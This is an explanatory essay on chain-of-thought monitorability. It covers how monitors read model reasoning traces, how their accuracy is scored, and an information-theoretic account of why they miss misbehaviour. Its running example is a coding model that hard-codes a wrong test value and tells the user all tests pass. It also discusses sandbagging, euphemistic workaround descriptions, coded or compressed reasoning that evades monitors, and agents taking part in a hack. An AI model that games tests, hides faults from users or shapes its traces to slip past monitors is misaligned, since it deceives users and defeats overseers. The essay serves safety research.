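# Monitorability as a relation between a reasoning trace, its monitor and the behaviour to be caught

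## What is a monitor looking for when it reads a model's reasoning?

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a safety technique for language models. Many of these models now write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. This text is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. A *monitor* reads the trace, sometimes along with other material, and judges whether a particular behaviour, its *target*, is present. A person can act as the monitor, but there is so much text that developers usually give the job to another model with written instructions. *Monitorability* is how well a given monitor, with given access, can detect a given target from a model's traces.

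Some writers use "monitorability" more broadly. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the term to everything an overseer might examine, including a system's actions and outputs, which makes the trace one kind of evidence among several.

### Why there is a trace to read

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a grader scores the final answer, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Usually nobody scores the trace. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that training can penalise an answer for looking dishonest, but the trace largely escapes that pressure. The trace may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat.

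Models have to write down their reasoning to do some tasks. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass each token (a word or piece of a word) up through a fixed stack of layers. A result worked out in a high layer can get back to a low one only if the model writes it out as a token and reads that token in again. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the *necessity* from the *propensity* to think out loud, and they trust propensity much less because later training or an awareness of being watched could override it.

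The difficulty at which a model needs to write out its reasoning varies between models and has been rising. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, includes a test by AISI on competition mathematics with no written reasoning allowed. AISI measured each model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take on problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's was 3.6 minutes, though AISI warns that leaked problems may have inflated Astra's figure.

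Even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning to complete a task, the incriminating part may be easy enough to leave out.

### A coding task with a bad test

Suppose a user asks a coding model to write a function that computes shipping charges, and says that the job is finished when twenty automated tests pass. Test 14 mistakenly expects a charge of 31 where the user's specification gives 30, so no function that follows the specification can pass all twenty. A well-behaved model would write the function correctly and tell the user about test 14. A less well-behaved one might add a line that returns 31 whenever the function receives the exact input from that test. All twenty tests would then pass, and the user would see a success. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting the score without doing the work that the score was supposed to measure.

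The trace might contain the sentence "Test 14 wants 31 but the spec gives 30, so I'll just return 31 for that input." A monitor told to look for cheating on tests can easily catch this. Once it flags the run, the developer's system can block the code, replace it with something safer or send the case for closer review. Korbak and colleagues cite real traces that are nearly as blunt, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

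Other traces are harder for a monitor to judge. In Impossible Coding Tasks, an OpenAI evaluation of this general kind, two of the company's models described their workarounds differently. GPT-5.6 Sol was more explicit that its workaround bypassed the constraint, while Astra often described its workaround as normal code modularisation. The monitor did worse with Astra on short traces of matched length. OpenAI attributes this mostly to where the monitor drew the line between suspicious and innocent, and partly to Astra's mildly euphemistic wording. It does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment.

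A monitor that looked only for admissions of cheating would miss such a case. A monitor has to work out from the text what the model did or is about to do, and then decide whether that counts as cheating.

### Faithfulness, legibility and coverage

Three other properties of traces are easy to confuse with monitorability.

A trace is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) count a step as faithful only if the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) encode the step's content and that encoding helps cause the output. If the coding model writes that it returns 31 because carriers round up, but it actually added the line because of the expected value in test 14, the trace is unfaithful even if it sounds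 reasonable.

*Legibility* is how easily a given reader can follow the trace. The note "t14 31/30, spcase" is a fair record of the cheat, but a newcomer won't understand it as a programmer who knows the model's shorthand would. AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than its predecessors. The testers could generally understand it, but they met more phrases with no clear meaning, though they expected some of these would make sense with the right context.

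*Coverage* is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the trace. A model could explain the shipping formula in forty accurate lines that any programmer could follow, yet never mention test 14, which is the part that matters.

Monitorability depends on the monitor and the behaviour it is meant to catch, as well as on the reasoning trace. Suppose a monitor instructed to look for rigged tests reads "I'll just return 31 for that input" and flags the run. If it also leaves honest runs alone, the cheating is monitorable for that monitor. Li and colleagues argue that evidence of faithfulness does not by itself establish monitorability, and that faithfulness cannot be inferred from monitorability either.

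### What the monitor gets to see

An *access condition* specifies what material the monitor receives. OpenAI tested Astra under three of them. A trace-only monitor received the inputs and the chain of thought. An action-only monitor received the inputs, the outputs and the model's tool use (such as running a program or editing a file), but not the reasoning. A full-context monitor received all of this material. Some researchers also give the monitor a reference answer so that it can check the model's work against a correct solution.

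In the shipping example, the trace-only monitor reads the plan to cheat but never sees the code, while the action-only monitor sees an odd line of code and has to infer its purpose. That is easy for a line this crude, and OpenAI likewise expects many highly destructive actions to be detectable without the trace. Misconduct is harder to detect when it looks like an honest mistake. A model that deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*, produces the same wrong answers as a less capable model. Averaged over OpenAI's evaluations, monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than monitors limited to actions.

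A monitor can also misjudge a clear trace if it has too little context. One of OpenAI's evaluations tests whether a model gets the user's confirmation before it takes certain steps. In some of the monitor's apparent misses, the model had relied on approval the user gave in a later message, which the trace-only monitor could not see.

The word "trace" itself covers more than one thing. Li and colleagues separate the raw trace, meaning the tokens that the model actually generated before its answer, from a processed version such as a provider's summary, and both of these from the explanation that finally reaches the user. For the shipping function the difference might look like this:

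- **Raw trace:** "Test 14 wants 31, spec gives 30. Could tell the user. Simpler to return 31 for that input."
- **Provider's summary:** "Resolved a discrepancy between the specification and test 14."
- **Final explanation:** "The function is complete and all twenty tests pass."

A monitor could catch the cheat from the first, might grow suspicious at the second and has nothing to go on in the third. A summary, as Li and colleagues describe it, can drop the hedging and backtracking that a monitor would need, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The final explanation may go further and aim at clarity or persuasion. (This part of their case is argument. Their own experiments used only activations and raw traces.)

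Outside testers run into these limits. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead. AISI used the ordinary customer interface and found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries never arrived during long simulated cyberattacks, so a monitor built on those summaries would have had very little to read. However, the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, declines to recommend publishing the raw traces, on the ground that public scrutiny would push developers to sanitise what their models write.

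### How to score a monitor

In an invented set of 100 runs of the shipping task, the model cheats in 10 and behaves honestly in 90. A monitor reads all the traces and flags 17 runs: 8 of the 10 cheating runs and, by mistake, 9 of the 90 honest runs.

*Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the target that the monitor flags, here 8/10, or 0.80. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the target that it does not flag, here 81/90, or 0.90. OpenAI calls these the true positive rate, or recall, and the true negative rate. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two, here 0.85.

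| Monitor | Cheats flagged, of 10 | Honest runs left alone, of 90 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the traces | 8 | 81 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Flags everything | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 90 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The monitor that flags everything has perfect sensitivity because it never misses a cheat, but whoever receives its output still has 100 runs to go through and knows no more about any of them than before. If a monitor ignores the traces and flags a fixed share *p* of runs at random, its flags are equally uninformative. On average, its sensitivity is *p* and its specificity is 1 − *p*, so the mean of the two is 0.5 for any *p*, which is why 0.5 counts as chance.

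Plain accuracy would give a strange ranking here, because the monitor that flags nothing gets 90 of the 100 runs right and the monitor that reads the traces gets 89.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't account for how rare the target is. If the first monitor reads 100,000 runs and one in every thousand is a cheat, it catches 80 of the 100 cheats and raises 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Serious misbehaviour in real use may well be rarer than that. When OpenAI simulated Astra's responses on 54,218 of its own staff's past coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 for serious misconduct, or 0.063%. Whether so many false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. As Korbak and colleagues note, a monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful if the response takes little effort, such as asking the model to try again. It is much less useful if an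 engineer has to respond to every flag.

### From position paper to production

Korbak and about forty co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations published their position paper in July 2025. Few safety proposals have had signatories from so many competing laboratories. They asked developers to build standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results alongside new models and weigh those results when deciding what to train or release. For example, if monitorability fell during a training run, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

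They called the opportunity fragile because it depends on training practices that could easily change. Heavier reinforcement learning might make traces less readable as English, since only the final answer earns a reward. Training the trace directly, to make it shorter or more polite, could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good but no longer reflects how it reached its decision. Training the answers to look good may also change the traces, because the same network writes both. And a new architecture might let models reason at length in internal numbers instead of words.

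Some of the decline has since happened. OpenAI reported a substantial drop in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, mostly because Astra writes shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly so. Astra can also control what its trace contains far better than earlier models. OpenAI is still looking for the cause, but is fairly confident that direct grading of the traces did not play a significant part. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines both this kind of control and the ability to reason without a trace. It calls both imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent.

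Meanwhile, laboratories have come to rely more on monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use, including in training, in evaluation, and by staff and customers, and its production monitor has full context. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of its internal system: probes on the model's activations, then a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent, then automated investigation and a human response. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated offline monitoring of training, evaluations and the company's internal use of its models.

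Investigators also read traces after the fact. In the summer of 2026, the evaluation group METR examined a hack involving the AI company Hugging Face in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken part. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts with their raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. METR had AI models do much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and was left with some doubt about whether the models had accurately reported what they read.

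## Is monitorability a property of the trace or a relation?

METR's doubts about the Hugging Face transcripts concerned its AI readers. People usually describe monitorability as a property of the model alone, which leaves little room for such doubts. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability has decreased. The system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, attributes the decrease to Astra's traces containing less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. But OpenAI reached this finding by using particular monitors on a chosen list of misbehaviours, and different monitors or a different list might have given a different result.

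### The relational claim

On the relational view, a monitorability score is a function of three inputs:

score = *f*(*T*, *M*, *B*)

*T* is the set of traces a model wrote on a collection of tasks. *M* is a monitor together with its access condition, and *B* is the target behaviour. The function *f* is the scoring rule the evaluator picked, such as balanced accuracy. *T* has to be a set because one run isn't enough to calculate sensitivity and specificity.

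The claim that monitorability is a relation is substantive because changing the monitor *M* or the target behaviour *B* can change the score a lot, even when the traces stay the same. If every sensible monitor ranked models in the same order on every sensible target, we could safely drop *M* and *B* and treat monitorability as a property of the traces alone.

Suppose the whole trace for one run of the shipping task is "Formula ok. t14 31 vs 30, spcase. 20/20." The model has hard-coded the answer to test 14, and its closing message to the user reports twenty passes without mentioning the faulty test. Two engineers, both told to flag rigged tests, read only the trace. A veteran who knows the model's shorthand flags the run. A newcomer thinks "spcase" means a special case in the tariff, perhaps a surcharge for islands, and doesn't flag it.

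The same veteran might instead be told to flag runs in which the model keeps a known fault from the user. This run is one of them, but the trace stops before the model writes its message, and many runs with similar traces end with an honest note about test 14. She can't tell from the trace that this run doesn't, so she lets it pass, even though she caught a different misbehaviour in the same trace.

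It matters here that both misbehaviours really happened, because a verdict can also change with the target simply because one behaviour is present and the other is absent. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor that takes its target from the prompt, and one of its example traces solves a problem in modular arithmetic. The correct label is "applied" when the target is reducing the exponent by Euler's method, and "not applied" when the target is a binomial expansion, which the trace never uses. This example shows only that a verdict needs a target. Showing that monitorability itself depends on the monitor and the target requires error rates.

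Yan and colleagues' benchmark covers eleven kinds of target, each with a narrow description and a broad one. For sycophancy, the narrow target is a specific appeal to authority pushing the model towards answer B, and the broad target is the model giving way to any outside pressure. The score is 100 times sensitivity times specificity, so a monitor that flags everything or nothing gets 0 and one that flags at random gets 25 at best. On reward hacking, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 11.42 with the narrow description to 57.60 with the broad one, while Grok-4.6's fell from 34.36 to 5.92. The benchmark has about two queries per trace, so the narrow and broad scores should be based on largely the same text.

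The description that makes reward hacking easier to catch in those traces depends on which monitor reads them. Yan and colleagues gave each monitor a single decision threshold for all eleven targets, which may exaggerate the swings, although a threshold is as much a part of a monitor as its prompt is.

### Two definitions that name the monitor

Several later papers start from a definition in Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability*, the work behind OpenAI's monitorability benchmark. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The paper adds that the experimenter chooses the property, and it follows Guan and colleagues in sorting these properties into three types. *Influence* covers why the model acted as it did, for example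 whether the expected value in test 14 led it to add the odd line. *Process* covers the steps it took or the topics it thought about, such as whether it considered telling the user. *Outcome* covers what it produced, here whether the code contains the special case.

Taken literally, the quoted wording makes monitorability an ability of the monitor, which is as one-sided as attributing it to Astra. The wording also omits the trace, so it covers a monitor that sees only actions. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) adds the trace back, defining monitorability as whether a monitor can detect a specified behaviour from the reasoning trace available to it.

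Li and colleagues define the term more strictly. They call a behaviour monitorable for a given class of monitors if a monitor in that class detects it, from the trace or the response, more accurately than a baseline does on held-out cases, which are cases not used to set the monitor up. This makes monitorability a yes-or-no question instead of a matter of degree, and the answer depends heavily on the baseline. In the invented set of 100 shipping runs, the monitor that read the traces had lower plain accuracy than one that flags nothing, but higher balanced accuracy. Against that baseline, the cheating is therefore monitorable only when measured by balanced accuracy. An evaluator who says "better than baseline" has to specify both the baseline and the kind of accuracy.

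The class of monitors also needs to be defined carefully. If the class is "language models", one success by the strongest model is enough for a trace to count as monitorable, and a developer who runs a much cheaper model learns little from that.

Researchers may attribute monitorability to the model even when their formula includes the monitor. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) defines a model as monitorable to the extent that the monitor's score tracks the target, which in that study is reliance on a hint. It measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen case with the target gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Replacing the monitor may therefore change the model's monitorability even when the model stays the same.

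Bürger and colleagues also slip between treating monitorability as a relation and treating it as a property of the trace. They adopt the relational definition but then require a monitorable trace to articulate the key factors behind the answer, which sounds like a requirement on the text. To check this, they have another language model judge whether the trace uses a given factor or merely repeats it. Although that judge agreed with their hand labels about 93 to 95% of the time on three datasets, the check still relies on one particular reader.

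### Scores for the trace itself

Scoring traces directly has practical advantages. To measure detection, an evaluator has to build situations in which a model misbehaves, identify when it did, and run a monitor over the results. Monitors also change from year to year, so new figures won't be comparable with old ones. A developer choosing between two training runs would prefer a measure that takes less work and stays comparable over time.

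Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, accept that monitorability "depends on the monitor in question" and propose a proxy. A language model with a fixed prompt, the *autorater*, reads each trace and gives it two scores, each from 0 to 4.

The mark for legibility depends on whether the person who wrote the prompt could follow the reasoning without help. A trace in a language other than the prompt's gets 0. Coverage depends on whether the trace contains every non-trivial step towards the final output, so that a person with the user's expertise could get there without further reasoning. The autorater's prompt includes worked examples for a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, where the question, in English, is how long the hypotenuse is:

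| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and works through the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same complete reasoning in German | 0 | 4 |
| Gives the arithmetic but never mentions the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." | 4 | 2 |

Emmons and colleagues score only tasks hard enough that the model needs to write out its reasoning, since on an easy task the trace may be a justification made up afterwards. They also keep only the runs that ended in a correct answer, because hard problems can leave a model confused and its trace messy, and they did not want the scores to measure that.

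The researchers tested the autorater by deliberately damaging good traces. Encoding the text in Base64, or rewriting it in an invented language, reduced legibility scores to between zero and half marks. Deleting steps lowered coverage and often left legibility unchanged. They then scored traces from five models on difficult benchmarks, and all scored highly. Gemini 2.5 Pro got over 99% of the available marks on both scales, and the lowest scorer, Qwen3 235B, got 97.3% for legibility and 95.3% for coverage.

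These scores are based on an unaided human reader who speaks the language of the prompt. The zeros are far too low for a monitor that can read German or decode Base64. Emmons and colleagues call their result a lower bound on general monitorability because an advanced AI monitor might follow traces that a person can't, and should also be able to follow any that a person can. The bound therefore applies to monitors that can do whatever that person can do, and a small, cheap monitor may not be able to.

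A further weakness, which Emmons and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that the autorater stands in for the human, so its ability determines which steps a trace can skip and still get full marks. If the rater can fill in a missing step but the human can't, the mark will be too high to be a lower bound for such a reader. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as rater, most marks barely moved, but Qwen3's legibility fell from 97.3% to 93.6%. They saw no substantial difference between the two sets of results, which is correct if the aim is to spot a collapse in readability.

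The target behaviour is harder to see because coverage concerns the reasoning that leads to the correct answer. Using it to predict whether a monitor will catch misbehaviour assumes that a model that writes out its reasoning on a chemistry question will also write out its plans to misbehave, at least when those plans take some reasoning. The measure can't test this assumption for sandbagging, because the filter discards every run with a wrong answer. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as an early warning about ordinary behaviour and want separate stress tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

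Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, go further towards treating monitorability as a property. They have GPT-5.6 Luna give the same two marks and define a trace's monitorability as the geometric mean of the marks, the square root of their product. The German trace gets √(0 × 4) = 0. When they trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, its average monitorability on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 3.794 to 3.480. A second round of training, which rewarded traces for being informative about the output, recovered 56.3% of that loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. They conclude that monitorability is a trainable attribute of the policy, meaning the model as something that acts.

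The training result is good evidence that *T* matters, but it does not show that *M* matters less, and training can improve the monitor too. Yan and colleagues left the monitored models unchanged and fine-tuned a monitor of only 4 billion parameters. With broad descriptions of the targets, it averaged 66.80, against 55.09 for the best general-purpose model they tried on the same traces. They had trained it on the same eleven kinds of target, so some of the lead may not carry over to new ones. Anwar and colleagues' own theory also allows for gains from a better monitor, since under it monitoring succeeds when the trace holds the relevant information in a form accessible to the monitor.

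According to Li and colleagues, *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek, Sprejer and colleagues, 2025) combines faithfulness and verbosity into one monitorability score. Neither quality measures how often a monitor succeeds at finding anything. Treating the score as monitorability assumes that the monitor can use whatever a faithful and verbose trace contains, and that such a trace would mention the behaviour to be caught. The veteran's second instruction shows how the latter assumption can fail, since "t14 31 vs 30, spcase" may be perfectly faithful and still give no hint of what the model will tell the user.

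Trace scores are already entering policy. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers to publish an average legibility score on the 0–4 scale with each major model. They found that Google DeepMind already reports legibility in line with this, while the leading developers still define the term differently. Their scheme treats readable traces and a monitor that catches harmful behaviour as separate conditions with separate indicators, so the legibility score doesn't stand for monitorability. They warn that a model can do well on every measure of trace quality and still evade its monitors. This seems the right role for trace scores, because they track something most monitors need and can fall before anyone has noticed a missed cheat.

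### Would a standard reader turn it back into a property?

A defender of the property view can accept that monitorability depends on the trace's reader and still propose measuring it with a standard reader. Fuel economy also depends on the driver and the road, but regulators measure it with a standard test drive, and people treat the figure on the label as a fact about the car.

Once the monitor *M* and the behaviour *B* are fixed, *f*(*T*, *M*, *B*) varies only with the traces *T*, so the result can fairly be called a property of the traces. A developer following one model through training needs exactly this kind of measure, and OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol makes sense when *M* and *B* are fixed. But OpenAI reports that the monitor's trouble with short traces on the impossible coding tasks came mostly from its decision threshold, which is a property of *M*.

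But the convention has to specify a target behaviour as well as a reader, and its figure applies to other readers only if someone can show that they resemble the standard one. Car buyers know roughly how their own driving compares with the test drive, but nobody has a similar rule of thumb for converting an unaided human's result into one for a production monitor that reads the trace alongside the tool calls and outputs.

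An *ideal* reader looks like a better candidate, because the choice isn't arbitrary. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) defines an ideal monitor that has the model's exact probability of producing each output, given the prompt and the trace, and judges every output correctly. *Uplift* is the paper's term for the accuracy this monitor gains from seeing the trace as well as the prompt. No other monitor with the same material can be more accurate, so the ideal monitor's score doesn't depend on anyone's skill at reading.

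Monitorability for an ideal monitor still depends on the target, since Anwar and colleagues define uplift for one chosen attribute at a time. It can also be very different from what a developer's own monitors achieve. If a model reasoned in a private code, the ideal monitor would read the code and catch every rigged test, while none of the developer's monitors could understand it. A report that these traces are highly monitorable would be true for the ideal monitor but dangerous to act on. Anwar and colleagues note more generally that their bound limits what any monitor can gain from the trace, but does not guarantee that a given class of monitors, such as prompted language models, will gain that much.

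So the ideal reader does yield a property of the traces, which is how much they reveal in principle about a given target. This is worth knowing because no improvement in monitors can raise it. Whether the cheats get caught, however, depends on how much the actual monitor gets out of the traces.

### Is every trace monitorable for somebody?

The opposite objection is that the relational view makes monitorability too easy to satisfy. For any hundred distinct traces, some rule flags exactly the right ones, even if the rule is just a list of them. If such a list counts as a monitor, every set of distinct traces is perfectly monitorable by some monitor, and the term no longer rules anything out.

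Li and colleagues insist on held-out cases, which rules out a monitor that relies on a list of a hundred traces, because the list doesn't help with a new one. Anwar and colleagues prove that even an ideal monitor gets no uplift from a trace that carries no information about the target beyond what the prompt already gives. If a model responds to the shipping prompt with the same trace whether or not it is about to cheat, no monitor can tell the two cases apart from the trace. That trace could even be empty, as long as it is also empty in honest runs, since a monitor could detect cheating if the trace were empty only when the model cheated.

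A reader with wider access can get round this. An engineer who sees the code will find the line that returns 31, whatever the trace contains, and Li and colleagues' definition allows for that by letting the monitor work from "the trace or response". To attribute the catch to the trace, one has to run the same monitor without the trace and compare the results.

The complaint has some force when a trace carries a little information in an awkward form, because "monitorable for some reader" is then a very weak claim. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* includes three kinds of reader: a prompted off-the-shelf language model, a language model fine-tuned to recognise reliance on hints, and a probe trained on labelled examples. The prompted model can succeed only if evidence of the hint appears in the text. The trained readers might detect a regularity that no person would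 notice, but training them requires examples already labelled for that behaviour, and none exist for a kind of misconduct that nobody has seen before.

A claim about monitorability is therefore only as informative as its description of the monitor and the target behaviour. "These traces are monitorable" is nearly empty. Another laboratory could check, and possibly refute, a claim such as "A prompted model that sees only the trace catches 8 of 10 rigged tests and wrongly flags 9 of 90 honest runs", which is close to what Li and colleagues' proposed reporting standard would have researchers state.

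## How much of a monitor's error comes from the trace, and how much from the reader?

When a monitor catches 8 of 10 rigged tests, the traces from the two missed runs may have contained nothing about test 14, or they may have contained "t14 31 vs 30, spcase" and the monitor misread it. In the second case the developer needs a better monitor, but that won't help in the first, where the developer has to change what the model writes. Anwar and colleagues separate these cases with an information-theoretic account of the ideal monitor and its uplift.

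### The best that any reader could do

The theory has four variables: the prompt *X*, the trace *Z*, the output *O* and the target *Y*. In the shipping task, *X* is the user's request with its twenty tests, *Z* is the model's reasoning, *O* is the finished function, and *Y* is "yes" if the function contains a special case for test 14. The model writes *Z* after reading *X*, and *O* after reading both. *Y* depends only on the prompt and the output, so anyone who judges the request and the code correctly can tell whether the cheat is there.

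The ideal monitor sees the prompt and the trace but not the code. It knows the exact probability of each function the model could write and judges each one perfectly. It adds up the probabilities of the functions that contain the special case and answers "yes" if the total is over one half. If a trace leads to a rigged function 75% of the time, the monitor answers "yes" and is right 75% of the time.

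Uplift, *δ*, is how much more accurate this monitor is than an equally ideal one that sees only the prompt. Suppose the model cheats in 10 of 100 runs. The best guess from the prompt alone is always "no", which is right 90 times. Suppose also that 12 traces mention returning 31, and that the model cheats in 9 of those runs and in 1 of the other 88. The monitor that sees the traces answers "yes" to the 12 and "no" to the rest, and is right 9 + 87 = 96 times. The uplift is 0.96 − 0.90 = 0.06.

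Because uplift uses plain accuracy, it can be zero even when a trace is informative, especially if the misconduct is rare. Suppose instead that the model calls test 14 strange in 50 of 100 traces, and cheats in 8 of those runs and 2 of the others. Cheating is four times as likely in runs with the remark, but "no" is still the better guess for every run, so the uplift is zero. A monitor that flagged all 50 runs with the remark would have a balanced accuracy of 0.67.

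*Mutual information* does register a clue like this. *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the average amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the target for someone who already knows the prompt. The unit here is the nat. Learning the result of a fair coin toss is worth ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, which is the same as one bit. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ *δ* ≤ √(2 · *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*))

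The proof starts from the change that a trace makes to the ideal monitor's probabilities. Accuracy can't improve by more than the total size of that change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the size of the change in terms of *KL divergence*, the extra surprise, in nats, from expecting one set of probabilities when another is true. The average of this divergence over all traces is the mutual information.

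The bound is most useful when the trace carries little information about the target. If it carries 0.005 nats, no monitor can gain more than 10 percentage points of accuracy from reading it. At 0.5 nats the bound reaches 100 percentage points, and from there it is no constraint, since accuracy can't rise by more than that anyway.

Anwar and colleagues also calculate the minimum information needed for a given accuracy. For a yes-or-no target that the prompt leaves at even odds, 70% accuracy takes at least 0.12 bits, 90% takes 0.53 and 99% takes 0.92. The minimum therefore rises more than three times as much between 90% and 99% as it does between 50% and 70%.

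### Information about the wrong thing

A trace can reveal a lot about the output and nothing about the target. Anwar and colleagues make this precise with an identity:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*)

The left-hand side is everything the trace reveals about the output. The first term on the right, *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*), is what the trace reveals about the target. The second, *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*), is what it still reveals about the output once we know whether the target is present.

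The identity follows from applying the chain rule, in two orders, to the information that the trace gives about the output and the target together. Taking the target first gives the right-hand side. Taking the output first gives the left-hand side plus *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *O*, *X*), the information that the trace adds about the target once the output is known. This term is zero because a correct judge who can see the code learns nothing more from the trace about whether the code contains a special case.

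None of these quantities can be negative, so if the trace contains no information about the output, it contains none about the target, and the uplift is zero. A trace can also contain information about the output and still give no uplift, because all of that information may concern other features of the output, as in the forty accurate lines that never mention test 14. For the same reason, a model that needs its trace to solve a task has to put information about its answer there, but not necessarily the information a monitor needs.

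The smallest example has an output of two bits, each an independent fair coin toss. The model writes the first bit in its trace and settles the second only when it writes the output. The traces are the same whichever target the monitor has:

| Target | Information about the target (nats) | Other information about the output (nats) | Accuracy from the prompt | Accuracy with the trace | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
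| The first bit | 0.693 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| The second bit | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Whether the bits match | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first bit appears in the trace in plain text, but that alone doesn't help predict whether the bits match. A match depends on both bits, and it remains as likely as not until the second bit is known.

For the first bit, the bound on uplift is √(2 × 0.693), or about 1.18. The actual uplift is 0.5, so the bound is a poor guide to its size. For the other two targets, the bound and the actual uplift are both zero.

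### Two ways for a real monitor to fall short

A real monitor has neither the model's exact probabilities nor perfect judgement. Anwar and colleagues treat it as doing the ideal monitor's calculation with substitutes. It has its own forecast *q* of what the model will output after this prompt and trace, and its own judgement *v* of whether an output has the target property. If *ε* is the average KL divergence between the ideal monitor's verdict probabilities and the real monitor's, the loss in accuracy is at most √(2*ε*), and

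*ε* ≤ information gap + elicitation error

The *information gap* is the average divergence between the model's true output probabilities and the forecast *q*. The *elicitation error* is the average divergence between the correct judgement and *v*, over outputs that the model produces. The newcomer who took "spcase" for an island surcharge has an information gap, because he expects the wrong code. A reader who foresees the exact line that returns 31, but mistakes it for ordinary exception handling, has an elicitation error.

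The proof compares the two monitors' joint probability distributions over the output and the verdict. The divergence between these distributions equals the information gap plus the elicitation error. Discarding a variable can never increase a divergence, so the divergence between the distributions over verdicts alone is at most this sum, and it may be much smaller.

An information gap can occur without any elicitation error. Suppose the two-bit model writes "heron" in its trace when the first bit is 0 and "plover" when it is 1. The target is the first bit, and the reader hasn't been given the code. The ideal monitor uses the model's true output probabilities after each word, so its accuracy is still 1.0 and the uplift is still 0.5. After either word, the ordinary reader gives each of the four possible outputs a probability of 1/4, while the model produces one of two outputs with a probability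 of 1/2 each. The information gap is ln((1/2)/(1/4)) = ln 2, or 0.693 nats. This reader would judge any output correctly, so the elicitation error is zero, but its accuracy in predicting the first bit from the trace is 0.5.

Other readers of the same traces fail differently, or don't fail at all:

| Reader | Information gap (nats) | Elicitation error (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal monitor | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
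| Doesn't know the code | 0.693 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Knows the code, but judges the second bit instead of the first, with 90% confidence | 0 | 1.204 | 0.5 |
| Knows the code, but is 99% sure that the second bit will be 0 | 1.614 | 0 | 1.0 |

The reader with the largest information gap makes no mistakes, because its bad forecast concerns a bit that the target doesn't depend on. For each of the three imperfect readers, the bound on lost accuracy is above 1, which is uninformative because accuracy can't fall by more than 1. The theory therefore shows where a monitor's error can come from, but it doesn't provide a way to attribute, for example, 70% of the error to the forecast and 30% to the judgement. These shares are also hard to measure in practice, because a language model acting as a monitor usually returns a verdict without a separate forecast.

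The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. To reduce the information gap, a developer can pick a monitor that predicts the model's behaviour better, or train one on examples of the model's prompts, traces and outputs. To reduce elicitation error, the developer can use a more capable monitor, more computation per verdict or better instructions. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for now, because language models are still poor at reasoning in hidden codes. OpenAI attributes its monitor's trouble on the Impossible Coding Tasks mostly to the decision threshold, which fits this expectation.

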